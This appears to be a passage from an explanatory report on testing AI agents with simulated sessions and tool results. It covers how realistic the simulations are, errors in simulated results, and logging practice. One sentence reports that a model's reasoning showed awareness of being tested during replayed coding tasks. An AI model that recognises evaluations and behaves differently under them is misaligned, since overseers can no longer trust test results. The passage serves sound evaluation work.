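This is strong evidence that the simulated sessions looked real to GPT-5.4, but other models may detect the simulation more easily. In OpenAI's later replay of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested much more often than the original traffic did. The sample also included only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete code, and reconstruction would be less accurate without it.

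A simulated tool result can also be plausible but wrong. If the simulator reports that a software test passed when it would really have failed, even a careful judge may not notice. In a single turn, the error affects one reply, but over months the agent could store the false result and base later work on it. Testers can reduce this risk by running commands on the real code, but for emails, calendars and outside services they have to rely more on saved data or simulated results. They should log the simulated results with the model's replies, because a second tester who runs the simulator again may get different ones.
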